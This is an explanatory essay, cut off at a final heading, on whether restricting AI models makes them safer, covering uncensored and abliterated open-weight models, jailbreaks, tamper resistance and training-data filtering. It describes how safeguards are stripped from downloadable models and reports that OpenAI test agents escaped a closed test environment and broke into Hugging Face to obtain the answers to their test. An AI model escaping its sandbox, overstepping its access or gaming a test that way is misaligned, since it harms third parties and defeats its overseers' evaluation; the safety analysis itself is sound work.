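# Does censoring AI make it more dangerous? Open and closed approaches to safety

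## What is claimed, and what the words mean

Large language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Their developers restrict what they will do. Most chatbots will not explain how to make a bomb, for example, and some avoid certain political subjects. People disagree about whether such restrictions make us safer. Some developers and writers believe that restricting AI models, and keeping the strongest ones behind company interfaces, leaves humanity more vulnerable in the long run. Others believe that a model anyone can download needs safeguards before release, because nobody can recall it afterwards. The disagreement is partly about facts and partly about terms, especially "censorship", which people use for at least three different things.

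A model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, and anyone with a copy of the file has the model. Scientific American compares the weights to billions or trillions of dials, which training adjusts until the system can predict and produce text. The developer of a *closed model* keeps the file on its own servers, and outsiders use the model through a website, an app or a programming interface. Anyone can download, run and change an *open-weight model*. Many people call such models "open source", but *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) points out that most releases leave out the training data and the training code, so "open-weight" is the more accurate term.

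Some arrangements fall between open and closed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which the British government commissioned and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio led, sets them out on a scale. OpenAI lets customers *fine-tune* GPT-5, or train it further on a small set of their own examples, but keeps the weights. The weights of Meta's Llama 4 and DeepSeek's R1 can be downloaded. BLOOM came with its data and code as well, under a licence that limits how people may use it. A developer can also offer *structured access*, keeping the weights but giving vetted people, such as security researchers, fuller use of a model than the public gets.

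### One request in two systems

Eric Hartford's essay *Uncensored Models* reproduces a request from a set of training examples for a model called WizardLM. In the request, a spy must hide the message "MEET ME TONIGHT" in the last letters of five quotations about success, without alerting any nearby AI systems. This is a harmless word puzzle, though it can't be solved as written because the message has thirteen letters. The answer in the training set doesn't mention this problem. It is a refusal, on the ground that an AI assistant cannot help with illegal or unethical activities such as espionage. This is an example of *over-refusal*, which means declining a legitimate request because it resembles a harmful one.

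Suppose someone types the puzzle into a closed chatbot. A *classifier* may screen it first. This is a separate program that blocks requests, and often answers, that it flags as harmful. If the puzzle gets through, the model's response depends partly on its *refusal training*, in which the developer trains it on examples of what to decline and how to decline it. This work takes "legions of workers", according to Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026). Because the customer has an account, the company can also check who they are, look for patterns of misuse and shut the account down.

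A company can also reverse a change to its model. OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025, and outside testers then found that the model flattered users to excess and encouraged self-harm (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, 2026). OpenAI went back to an earlier version. The same control would let a company fix a foolish refusal of a spy puzzle for every user at once.

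An outsider who gets a refusal cannot directly see which of these layers produced it, but *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) offers a rough way to tell. An error message, or a stock sentence in place of the model's answer, probably comes from a filter. A refusal in the model's own varying words probably comes from training. Because the model picks its words partly at random, the same question may get an answer on a second try.

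Suppose the same person downloads an open-weight model and enters the same puzzle. Refusal training changes the weights, so it travels with the file, and the first reply may well be the same refusal. The developer's other safeguards are not part of the weights. The developer can supply a classifier alongside the model, but Casper and colleagues say it is trivial for the user to switch off. The user needs no account and can run the model without an internet connection, so the developer never learns of the request.

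A user who dislikes the refusal can also remove it by fine-tuning the model on examples that contain no refusals, or by *abliteration*, which alters the weights directly so that the model no longer refuses. The easiest way is to download a copy that somebody else has already altered, known as an *uncensored model*. An uncensored model will try to answer the spy puzzle, but it will also try to answer the bomb request, because removing all refusals removes the sensible ones along with the silly ones.

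### Three things called censorship

The most familiar kind of restriction is refusing requests that could help someone do harm, and in the spy puzzle it was applied by mistake. Critics who call this censorship mean that a company has decided which information an adult may have. Defenders call it safety and point to requests for help making explosives or malicious software.

A second use of "censorship" concerns opinions and political facts. In *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?*, Yadav, Ortu and colleagues (2025) give the example of Qwen 2.5, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, which refused a question that is sensitive in China but answered a comparable one about France. They count as censorship only refusals that suppress politically sensitive material. To try to measure it, they built 3,600 prompts, half from tweets that had drawn censorship in various countries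 and half from questions sensitive in China, which they rewrote for other countries. They gave each prompt to seven models in its full, provocative form, then asked the models simply whether they could answer questions about the topic.

Write *R_r* for the share of provocative prompts that a model refuses outright and *R_c* for the share of bare ones. The quantity of interest is then

S = 1 − R_c / R_r

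which is the fraction of refusals that go away with the provocative wording. To take invented figures, a model that refuses 40% of the provocative prompts and 10% of the bare ones has S = 0.75. The quarter of refusals that remain count as censorship, since a bare topic asks for nothing harmful. By this standard Yadav and colleagues found that most of the seven models censor to some degree. The test has a limit, though. It can show that a model is touchy about a subject, but not why, and a government order and a nervous legal department would give the same result.

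It also misses answers that mislead without refusing, which Yadav and colleagues call soft censorship and leave out of their study. These answers can be harder to notice than a refusal, which shows the user that something is missing. Sherwood News found an example when a Chinese model described the re-education camps for Uyghurs as a "controversial vocational education and training program".

The third use refers to leaving material out of the training data, so that the model never learns it and has nothing to refuse. For example, Casper and colleagues describe filters that take out documents on dangerous biology. Removing the refusals from such a model would not give it the missing knowledge, which someone would have to supply.

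These categories overlap. Harmful requests and political facts are subjects, while data filtering is a method, and a state could order developers to filter political facts out of training data too. The distinctions still matter, because an objection to Qwen's silence about China is not a reason for any model to explain nerve agents, and a person can consistently want models to discuss China but not nerve agents.

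### Hartford's argument from liberty

Hartford, a former Microsoft engineer who makes uncensored models, published his essay in May 2023 because people kept asking how he made them. Many open models at the time learned to converse from questions and answers produced by ChatGPT. They also learned its refusals, so hobbyists inherited OpenAI's judgments about what to decline, along with what Hartford sees as a liberal and progressive slant. Before training his own models, Hartford removed the refusals and whatever he judged to be bias from this data. The essay doesn't answer two fair questions that a reader raised in the comments, namely how anyone could identify a biased answer and whether Hartford was just replacing that bias with his own.

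He gives several reasons for wanting such models to exist. He argues that American popular culture is not the only culture, and that Democrats, Republicans, Christians and Muslims each deserve a model that suits them. He also says that restrictions interfere with legitimate uses. A novelist may need to write villains who do terrible things, and being curious about how bombs work is very different from building one. Finally, he thinks a program on his own computer should do what he asks without arguing, just as his toaster toasts when he wants it to.

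The last of Hartford's four reasons is what he calls "composable alignment". He uses "alignment" to mean the values and refusals that training builds into a model. He wants these in a separate layer that whoever runs the model can choose and add, which requires an unaligned model underneath. "I do not oppose alignment," he later told 404 Media for *Andreessen Horowitz Funds ‘Uncensored’ AI*. He wants service providers to choose the alignment, so that a Catholic charity and Planned Parenthood can each run an assistant with its own rules.

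Hartford's argument is about liberty, not survival. He wants uncensored models "for science and freedom and composability and sexy stories and the lulz". He concedes that it is "unarguably a good thing" for popular, public-facing chatbots to resist dangerous questions, and he calls OpenAI's alignment pretty good for general purposes.

The concession fits the idea of layers, in which the operator of a public service adds the safeguards and a private owner may leave them off. But when the operator is also the user, only the person the safeguards should restrain can add them. 404 Media's reporter ran two of Hartford's models on a local machine. One of them, Dolphin, responded to a question about suicide with a warning and a hotline number, but when the reporter insisted, it gave an answer that ChatGPT would not give. Hartford holds that users are responsible for what they do with a model's output,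 just as they are with a knife or a car.

He also asked GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, to explain why he was wrong, and published the result as *GPT-4's rebuttal to Uncensored Models*. The rebuttal makes five points:

- People can use a model without constraints to spread misinformation, harass others or incite violence.
- If every interest group deserves its own model, that includes hate groups.
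- A compliant answer may still be false or harmful.
- The comparison with a toaster fails, because AI affects people other than its owner.
- Filtering a dataset cannot settle an ethical question, which needs social and legal debate.

Hartford then had GPT-4 write the opposing argument. The reply was that the law should punish people who misuse a tool instead of limiting the tool, that extremists are a matter for the police, and that what counts as "helpful" depends on the person asking. It also included the claim that restrictions slow invention and a comparison with driving, which society allows while holding bad drivers to account. Hartford thought both sides had some validity but called his own argument "stronger and, of course, correct".

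GPT-4 wrote both cases on request, so neither has any authority beyond its arguments. The misuse objection is weaker than it looks because it leaves out *marginal risk*, the harm that an uncensored model adds beyond what other models, the web and existing tools already make possible. If the model tells people only what a search engine would, the objection loses most of its force. The comparison with driving is also flawed. Police can use number plates and licences to find the driver responsible, but a developer who has published weights cannot trace a particular misuse to its source, as Tse and colleagues note. Hartford's case relies heavily on punishing harm after the fact, which is hardest to do when the program leaves no record outside the user's own computer.

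### From liberty to survival

A stronger claim is that restrictions on AI endanger people, possibly everyone, over the long run. This claim combines arguments by several authors with rather different worries, and no single text appears to make all of it. It has four premises.

1. Restrictions bind defenders more than attackers. Criminals will get unrestricted models regardless, while people who follow the rules run into refusals when they try to protect themselves. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, whose author is neutral on the matter, gives the slogan: "when AI is outlawed, only outlaws will have AI".

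2. Closed access concentrates power. If a few companies and governments hold the full models and everyone else gets a limited version, the gap may become permanent. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops a tool for removing refusals, told the American broadcaster NPR, whose story Michigan Public carried, that such an arrangement "will lock in power structure forever", and Jeremy Howard's essay *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) makes a similar case.

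3. Training a model to withhold corrupts the model. A system that learns to keep back what it knows may, on this view, learn concealment as a general habit, and would then be harder to trust as it grows more capable.

4. Restriction hides danger from researchers and the public. Some research into how models work requires the weights themselves. Abeba Birhane, who studies bias in training data, told 404 Media that flawed open datasets at least let people see what is in them, whereas with OpenAI "it's difficult to know".

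Any of these claims could be true while the others are false, and they call for different remedies. If refusals hamper defenders, a company can lift them for vetted defenders and keep the weights private. That would not reduce the concentration of power and might increase it, since the company would decide who counts as a defender. If outsiders cannot see the dangers, auditors need the weights, but that doesn't mean everyone does.

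Someone who accepts the premise about corruption should want safeguards moved out of the model and into a classifier around it. Only a closed system can enforce such a classifier. Taken alone, then, the premise is an argument against refusal training and, if anything, for closed models.

Even if all four premises were true, they would not establish that people are safer without restrictions. For that, openness must prevent more harm than it adds, and none of the premises concerns how much harm it adds.

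### Safeguards before publication

The opposing claim is that nobody can recall, monitor or patch published weights, so any safeguards must be in place before anyone downloads the model.

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists the controls a developer loses over every copy of a model that leaves its servers: monitoring usage, limiting how much one customer can ask, revoking access, updating safeguards, investigating abuse and discontinuing the model. OpenAI could withdraw its GPT-4o update, but it cannot withdraw gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people download from the hosting site Hugging Face more than three million times a month, by Casper and colleagues' count. A hosting site can take a model down, and according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* this is a real obstacle for casual wrongdoers, but it does not stop a determined person who has a copy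 or can find one elsewhere.

Tse and colleagues add that a developer can open a closed model at any time but can never undo the release. Their reasoning is ordinary prudence about irreversible steps, though to critics it seems like a reason to wait forever.

Weidmann's "forever" is also a claim about irreversibility, but it supports the opposite conclusion. He argues that waiting leads to a concentration of power that nobody can undo.

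The same properties make publishing a model both useful and hazardous. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) lists five distinctive properties of downloadable models: more people can use them, adapt them and run them locally, and the developer can neither withdraw access nor monitor use. For example, running a model locally lets a hospital keep patient records on its own machines, but it also lets a criminal use the model without the developer seeing.

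Few on this side want to ban open weights. *MAIAM* would withhold only the most capable tier. Tse and colleagues limit their framework to models at or near the frontier. Some of them work at Z.AI, which publishes such models itself, so they are unlikely to be motivated by a general hostility to openness. They also note that the largest models take a lot of computing power and expertise to run and fine-tune, which concentrates the misuse risk among well-resourced actors.

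Tse and colleagues also leave *loss of control*, the risk that very capable AI systems escape human direction, out of their framework because they see no substantial evidence that publishing weights increases this risk. Their argument covers misuse and accidents. The survival claim is also partly about misuse, but its premises about power and about corrupted models concern other kinds of catastrophe, so someone could accept everything Tse and colleagues say about misuse and still hold those premises.

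The demand for safeguards first also assumes that effective safeguards exist. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) warns that users can bypass built-in safeguards through fine-tuning or clever prompts. Casper and colleagues go further, saying that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo the safeguards of any model, so a developer can only hope to make this difficult. *Tamper resistance* is the amount of effort it takes. If that effort stays small, requiring safeguards first means that a dangerous model should not be published.

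## Whether safeguards can last in a model anyone can download

Anyone with a copy of a model can easily remove its refusal training. Leaving dangerous material out of the training data gives protection that lasts much longer, at least for biology. However, researchers have tested this mostly on small models, and it works better for some dangers than others.

### What refusal training changes

Developers build a language model in two stages. During *pretraining*, the model learns to predict the next *token*, a word or piece of a word, in an enormous collection of text, and acquires most of its knowledge. During *post-training*, the developer turns it into an assistant. Refusal training is part of this second stage. It teaches the model to decline questions about explosives but doesn't remove what the model learned about them during pretraining.

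Researchers can measure how much post-training changes by comparing a model with its earlier self. At each point in an answer, a language model gives a probability to every possible next token. Write *p(w)* for the probability that the refusal-trained model gives to token *w*, and *q(w)* for the probability that the original gave it. The usual measure of the gap is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

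D = Σ p(w) log [p(w) / q(w)]

where the sum runs over all possible tokens. D is zero when the two models agree and grows as they diverge. If refusal training had changed the model throughout, D would stay high from the beginning of an answer to the end. In fact, according to *ShallowDefend* (2026), current models differ from the originals almost exclusively in the first few tokens. In effect, the model has learned to open with an apology.

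*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) traces this to the way models write. A model chooses each token to fit the ones before it, so after an apology the rest of the refusal usually follows, leaving little for training to correct. For the same reason, a model that has begun a harmful answer tends to continue it.

*Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) cites findings that post-training shifts the internal signal for refusal but leaves the model's representations of knowledge unchanged. Models also seem to represent a request's harmfulness separately from refusal, so a model without refusals may still detect that a bomb request is harmful and answer it anyway. In one study, as few as 5% of a model's neurons accounted for over 90% of the causal effect on its safety behaviour.

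*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes earlier researchers who described fine-tuning as producing a "wrapper" around abilities that remain in the model. That description may be too simple. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, concludes that the evidence fits it in selected models and settings, but does not show that post-training affects only style or that safety as a whole is a filter added at the end. Even so, refusals are separate enough from the rest of the model that people can remove them from published weights with few resources.

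### How many uncensored models there are

In May 2026 the Financial Times worked with Alice, an AI security company, to remove the safeguards from Meta's Llama 3.3. *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026), published in the Irish Times, reports that this took less than ten minutes and no specialist hardware. The altered model answered a question about a poison that the original had refused to discuss. A version of Google's Gemma 3 answered a question about a chemical attack, wrote code for stealing credit card information and produced stories describing child sexual abuse.

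The demonstration shows that removing refusals no longer takes an expert, though it covered only a few models and the story doesn't report whether the dangerous answers were correct. Google called the problem "a known technical challenge facing all open models" and said it tests its models rigorously before release. Meta declined to comment.

Counting such models is harder. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), a study of their use in cybercrime, describes finding them at scale as the biggest barrier to studying them. Several groups have tried to count them, but their totals differ because they counted different things.

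The most detailed count is 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026). The company searched Hugging Face for 55 keywords, some in Chinese and Japanese, and went through everything that 15 prolific uploaders had published. This produced 17,727 candidates dating from January 2024 to early March 2026. GPT-5 then rejected about 30% as false hits and classified 3,471 as original uncensored models. Another 8,164 were redistributions, which are copies compressed and repackaged, usually to run on ordinary computers. The rest were blends of several models and a few datasets.

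No person checked GPT-5's sorting, and 10a Labs did not measure how often it was wrong. The totals also count pages on Hugging Face rather than distinct sets of weights, and leave out private collections and other hosting sites. They are therefore only a rough guide to the size of the trade.

According to 10a Labs, people published about 89 originals a month until November 2025, when a tool that automates the work came into use, and about 338 a month afterwards. The later rate implies about 1,500 originals, by all methods combined, in the four and a half months after the tool appeared. The tool's developer, Weidmann, told the Financial Times that people had used it to make more than 3,500 models, which had been downloaded 13 million times in total. His count runs about two months later and may include copies, so the two counts don't necessarily conflict, but his figures are self-reported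 and should be treated with caution.

The copies keep a model available after its maker, or Hugging Face, takes the original down. According to 10a Labs, one account that had published 936 redistributions has since disappeared from Hugging Face along with its models, but copies persist elsewhere. However, three accounts produced 52% of all the redistributions, so a host that wanted to make uncensored models harder to get would achieve more by acting against a few large redistributors than by pursuing more than a thousand original makers.

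*Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025), an earlier study by Bahrad Sokhansanj of Drexel University, counted 8,608 repositories of models with altered safeguards. Sokhansanj also tested 20 modified models, chosen as representative, with unsafe requests, such as for election disinformation or criminal instructions. The models complied with 74.1% of these requests, according to 10a Labs. That figure measures only whether a model tries to answer, so a confident but wrong recipe counts as compliance.

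Sokhansanj found that more than half of the models came in a format designed for consumer hardware, although people downloaded the uncompressed versions most.

The NPR story that quoted Weidmann gives a narrower figure, reporting that Hugging Face listed over 6,000 abliterated models in May 2026, compared with about 600 in 2024. NCITE, a counterterrorism research centre at the University of Nebraska at Omaha, found that abliterated models outnumbered those altered by other methods. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* identified about 11,000 uncensored models by starting with a small set of examples and using machine learning to find the rest.

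These numbers can't be added together, because the same model can appear in all of them. They also don't show how many people use the models or what for. To study that, 10a Labs looked for software built on uncensored models and found 1,643 projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. GPT-5 was again the likely source of error. The company classed 25% of the projects as explicitly malicious and the rest as ambiguous, and the largest group was general-purpose chatbots. About 30% of the projects ran on Dolphin models, which Hartford created.

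### Putting refusals back

Hartford's idea of composable alignment needs an unaligned model to which each operator can add its own rules. Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues tested part of this idea in *Turning the Spell Around* (2025) by adding refusals to four Dolphin models.

Their method strengthens the internal signal that goes with refusing and makes the change permanent in the weights without further training. The Dolphin models had very little of this signal, so the researchers first brought it out with a written instruction to reject harmful requests, which they removed before testing. They then gave each model 550 harmful requests and had another model judge the answers. They also tried *jailbreaks*, prompts worded to get round a model's refusals.

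| Dolphin 3.0 model built on | Harmful requests refused, before → after | Jailbreaks that worked, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (1 billion parameters) | 23.5% → 46.0% | 98.5% → 88.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 (3 billion) | 50.0% → 86.0% | 96.7% → 70.4% |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion) | 65.8% → 100.0% | 94.0% → 82.8% |
| Mistral (24 billion) | 64.4% → 92.0% | 87.5% → 63.2% |

The jailbreak figures are for WildJailbreak, the hardest of the collections they used. Parameters are the individual numbers that make up the weights.

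The "before" column shows that three of these supposedly uncensored models already refused at least half of the harmful requests, so "uncensored" is a matter of degree.

In other respects the experiment supports Hartford's view. Refusals rose sharply, but the models still complied with more than 99% of harmless instructions, and their average scores on six tests of general ability hardly changed. An operator can apparently make a model safer without making it much less useful. A school, for example, could add refusals to a Dolphin model before giving it to pupils.

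The added layer is weak, however. Most of the hardest jailbreaks still worked on every model, and Abu Shairah and colleagues say the method should supplement other defences, not replace them. Without the written instruction, three of the four models refused less than they had at the start. The method also added only a general tendency to refuse harmful requests. Hartford wanted a Catholic charity and Planned Parenthood to be able to install different values, which is much harder to do and to measure.

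Even a perfect method would let whoever runs the model choose its rules. Protecting against an owner who means harm requires safeguards that the owner can't change, which is the opposite of what Hartford wants.

### Training a model to resist changes

Researchers have tried to build such safeguards into finished models. One approach, *unlearning*, trains a model to suppress its knowledge of a subject, whereas refusal training only teaches it to decline requests. A version called *circuit breaking* disrupts the model's internal processing when the subject comes up. Other approaches simulate attacks during training so that the model learns to withstand them.

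Developers of these defences often report that they survive fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of examples. But Casper and colleagues find that when other researchers attack the same kinds of defences, the best last only several hundred *steps*, each a small adjustment to the weights. Methods that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency. One likely reason developers report better results is that they train against a narrow class of attacks, and outsiders can choose a different one.

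Some of these defences fail even when nobody is trying to remove them. O'Brien and colleagues took models protected by circuit breaking and fine-tuned them on ordinary Wikipedia text, and the protection quickly wore off. A hospital that fine-tuned such a model on its own paperwork could remove the safeguard without knowing it.

It is also hard to tell how well a defence works. Besides fine-tuning models, people merge them, cut parts out of them and compress them, and each of these changes can weaken safeguards. Casper and colleagues say that nobody has yet tested tamper-resistant training adversarially against changes other than fine-tuning. They add that the technical reports for most leading open-weight models contain no tampering tests, and that OpenAI's gpt-oss is the only exception they know of.

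A developer could instead avoid handing over the whole model. Casper and colleagues discuss splitting it, so that some layers run on the user's machine and the rest on the developer's server. This slows the model down, because the two parts must constantly exchange data, and attackers may be able to reconstruct the missing layers. Another option is to publish the model in encrypted form and control how its inputs are encrypted. Current techniques can handle only tens of millions of parameters, while the smallest model in the table above has a billion. Neither arrangement is an open-weight release in the ordinary sense, but Casper and colleagues treat both as possible intermediate steps that would let a developer watch how people use a model before publishing it in full.

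Models can also carry watermarks, which are hidden marks that identify them. Watermarks built into the weights are more durable than other kinds. A watermark could help an investigator establish which model somebody used, and perhaps which altered version, but it would not identify the user.

### Leaving the knowledge out

The most durable safeguard found so far is filtering the training data, which happens before there is a model to alter. The main test of this idea is *Deep Ignorance*, a paper by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, the University of Oxford and EleutherAI, a research group that publishes open models.

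O'Brien and colleagues wanted models that knew little about biological threats but were otherwise normal. They had a language model extract a list of telltale terms from 24,453 scientific documents on the subject, then searched the whole training collection for those terms. They kept every document with fewer than two of the terms, about 92% of the collection. For the rest, they trained a classifier on 198,184 examples to separate documents on biological threats from harmless ones that mentioned pathogens.

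They used these tools to make a strong filter and a weaker one. The strong filter skipped the classifier and deleted everything the word list caught, which was 8.42% of the documents in the main part of pretraining and 9.36% in a shorter final phase. The weaker filter did the same in the main part but used the classifier in the final phase, where it removed 4.96%. Both deleted a good deal of harmless text, because the researchers preferred losing some ordinary biology to letting something dangerous through. The full filtering process used less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model.

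They then trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. They trained one on the unfiltered collection for comparison.

O'Brien and colleagues tested what the models knew with WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of knowledge that is related to biological weapons but harmless enough for scientists to publish and discuss. A model can score 46% by always picking the longest answer, while guessing among four options should score 25%. They therefore dropped every question that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. They also made a second version of 1,076 questions in which the model never sees the options side by side and so can't compare them.

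The filtered models did no better than chance on this second version. They did worse than the unfiltered model on the multiple-choice version, as intended, though circuit breaking lowered the scores further. Tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading comprehension showed no loss of ability in unrelated subjects.

The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material by fine-tuning them on 305 million tokens of text about biological threats, in about 10,000 steps. The models resisted throughout, and the researchers reported a more than tenfold improvement over the best post-training defences. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text, which had undone circuit breaking, made no difference to the filtered models. The one weakness was that directly manipulating the models' internal activity raised their scores on the multiple-choice version of the test, but not on the other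 version. The researchers therefore suspected that the models had picked up test-taking tricks rather than biology.

They also tried teaching the models falsehoods by having Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the scientific documents with errors and adding the results to the training data. The false documents gave little extra protection and often raised the models' scores, perhaps because even wrong biology made the models more familiar with the subject.

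### When the missing information is in the prompt

A filtered model can still use information supplied in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the summaries of biology papers. They tested models closed-book, where the model had to rely on its own knowledge, and open-book, where the prompt included the summary that contained the answer. The filtered models did well on the open-book version. This matters because many AI systems can now search the web and add what they find to their own prompts.

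Models that also had circuit breaking resisted answering even when the prompt contained the answer. But the two defences together failed against an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the documents, as did every other defence the researchers tried.

How serious this is depends on how much the model contributes once it has the documents. O'Brien and colleagues argue that the model may contribute little, since someone who can find the right paper for it can also read that paper. Casper and colleagues suggest, however, that a model that knows biology may search for answers in the field better than one that doesn't, just as human experts search their own field better than novices do. If so, filtering would still hinder a model connected to the web. They know of no direct test of this in large models.

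O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the same weakness could be useful in closed models. A company could train a model without the dangerous material, keep that material in a separate database, and connect the two only for customers it trusts. This is a kind of composable safety in which the detachable layer is knowledge rather than refusals, but it works only while the company controls the database.

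### How much resistance is enough

O'Brien and colleagues concede that ten thousand steps isn't very much in absolute terms. Their attack took about 17 hours on two high-end chips. Anyone able to run a hundred steps can almost certainly run several thousand more at little extra cost. Casper and colleagues, two of whom led the *Deep Ignorance* study, say attacks on this scale might take only minutes and cost tens of dollars.

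The better argument for filtering is that an attacker needs data to train on. O'Brien and colleagues had a ready-made collection of documents. It had cost over $200,000 to make, along with its tests, even though its contents were fairly harmless. Someone who wanted to teach a model to help with a real weapon would need more dangerous material and the expertise to recognise it, and a person with that expertise needs the model less. This is plausible, but nobody has measured it. Casper and colleagues say it is still unclear whether having to find the data would slow attackers down.

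*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports that a developer could train filtered material back into a model fairly efficiently, while an adversary would still find it expensive. A company could therefore publish a filtered model and keep a fuller version for vetted users, without training two models from scratch.

Newer work suggests that models can be made more resistant still. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) left a subject out of the training data and also, at intervals during pretraining, adjusted the model's weights to make it worse at predicting text on that subject. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. To bring a 1-billion-parameter model trained this way to the level of an unfiltered model, an attacker needed over 20 times as much medical text as after filtering alone. Stronger suppression also made the model somewhat worse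 on the text it was supposed to stay good at, although this trade-off improved with model size.

Models of 1 billion and 6.9 billion parameters are tiny by current standards. Casper and colleagues ask whether larger models, which learn more from each example, will need more thorough filtering, because a few missed documents may be enough to teach them the filtered subject. The available evidence suggests the opposite. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites experiments in which filtering reduced ability in the chosen subject more as the models grew, although the largest had 1.8 billion parameters, far fewer than a leading model.

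Some developers filtered the training data for their biological models before anyone had established how well this kind of filtering resists tampering in such models. According to the same paper, the developers of Evo 2, a model trained on genetic sequences, left out the genomes of viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants. The developers of ESM3-open, which works with proteins, excluded many viral proteins.

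### Why biology is easier to filter than hacking

Filtering works best on precise facts that appear in a small share of documents. Knowledge about dangerous viruses fits this description because a model can't infer how a particular experiment turned out, and most of the relevant text comes from a recognisable scientific literature. O'Brien and colleagues could delete 8% of the documents, much of it harmless material, and still have a normal model.

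Filtering works less well on attitudes. O'Brien and colleagues report that when other researchers filtered out toxic text and then trained the models to refuse harmful requests, the models were sometimes easier to manipulate than unfiltered ones. One proposed explanation is that a model has to understand harmful behaviour to recognise and resist it. Kawin Ethayarajh of the University of Chicago similarly said in the Financial Times story that filtered models could be "naive" and fail to notice when someone was using them maliciously.

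O'Brien and colleagues accept the explanation for attitudes but not for knowledge. A model can learn to be rude or to go along with a bad request from almost any human writing, but it needs specific facts to help with a virus. If they are right, filtering and refusal training do different jobs. An uncensored copy of a filtered model would answer questions about biological weapons but could provide little information.

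Even in science the results are uneven. Casper and colleagues cite work in which filtering out narrower scientific topics did not produce durable safeguards, and one attempt that was ineffective in gpt-oss. Comparisons are difficult because developers seldom publish how much they filtered or how. A word list in one language will also miss documents in others, and a model might work out a dangerous fact from harmless ones that no filter would catch. Tse and colleagues, who consider filtering one of the strongest defences, say that researchers have not yet established which training content leads to which abilities.

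This last problem is worst with hacking. Breaking into a computer system usually depends on finding a mistake in a program, which a programmer also has to do to fix it. The skill comes largely from reading code and understanding how it can go wrong. A filter could remove ready-made attack software and criminal forums, but the model would still learn the skill from ordinary code, bug reports and security advice. If a developer removed enough of that material to prevent this, the model could no longer program well, and programming is one of the main things people want these models for.

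Casper and colleagues list this as an open question and give offensive hacking and defensive security as an example of abilities that may be too intertwined to separate. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* makes the related point that, for any knowledge with both good and bad uses, the developer cares about what the model will do for a particular user, but a filter can control only what the model knows. Refusals do act on what the model will do, since a model can help fix a security flaw and refuse to help exploit it. But anyone who publishes a strong coding model has to rely on refusals, which mainly restrain people who don't want to remove them.

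## When refusals stop defenders

People who defend computer systems usually follow the rules of the services they use, so refusals restrain them too. In July 2026, leading companies' hosted models blocked requests from Hugging Face, the model-hosting site, while it was investigating a break-in, so Hugging Face used an open-weight model instead. The case is good evidence that safeguards can hinder defenders, but weaker evidence that defenders need open weights, because a company can relax its safeguards for people it has vetted, as OpenAI and Anthropic increasingly do.

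### The break-in

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) describes an intrusion into part of the company's internal systems over a weekend. The intruder reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials (passwords and keys that give access to other systems). Hugging Face found no sign of tampering with the public models on its site. It concluded that an AI agent, a program in which a language model carries out a long series of actions by itself, had run the whole attack.

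The company's monitoring system, which uses language models to sort real alarms from false ones, had spotted the intrusion. Investigators then had to work out from a log of more than 17,000 events what the intruder had done, which credentials it had touched and which actions were decoys. They gave the log to their own AI agents and finished the job in hours instead of the usual days.

Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with leading models from commercial providers, which it didn't name in its disclosure. The work involved submitting large amounts of real attack commands and malicious code, and the providers' safeguards blocked these requests. Hugging Face complained that the safeguards "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". It switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.AI. Because the model ran on Hugging Face's own machines, the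 attacker's data and the credentials in the log never left them.

A blocked request may not be the only problem. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, quotes Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, as saying that defenders in the middle of an incident can't risk "getting your account flagged" either. Delangue is not a neutral witness, because his business depends on open models and he had already opposed restricting them. But OpenAI, whose interests are quite different, also admits that its safeguards can block legitimate defensive work.

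### Who the attacker was

When Hugging Face published its account, it didn't know which model had attacked it. It wrongly suggested either a jailbroken hosted model or an open-weight model without restrictions. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models had carried out the attack during a test of their hacking ability. The models were GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype that the company never meant to release.

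OpenAI had put the agents in a closed test environment. They found a way out to the internet, guessed that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, and broke in to get them. According to OpenAI's technical report, the break-in took place between 11 and 13 July. The company had already investigated suspicious activity by its test agents in late June and early July, and resumed the tests on 7 July. It took until 19 July to detect the activity that led it to discover the break-in.

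To test the models' capabilities, OpenAI had reduced their refusals and switched off the classifiers that its public products use to screen hacking requests. The report claims that the safeguards on those products would have flagged the activity as unsafe. OpenAI has an obvious interest in this conclusion, but if it is correct, the kind of screening that obstructed Hugging Face's investigators would also have obstructed the attack.

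Hugging Face's experience only partly supports the premise that restrictions hinder defenders more than attackers. It clearly shows a restriction hindering a defender. But the premise also includes the claim that criminals will get unrestricted models regardless, and the incident is not evidence for that. There was no criminal, and the attacking models were closed models whose developer had removed the restrictions.

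### Two readings of the case

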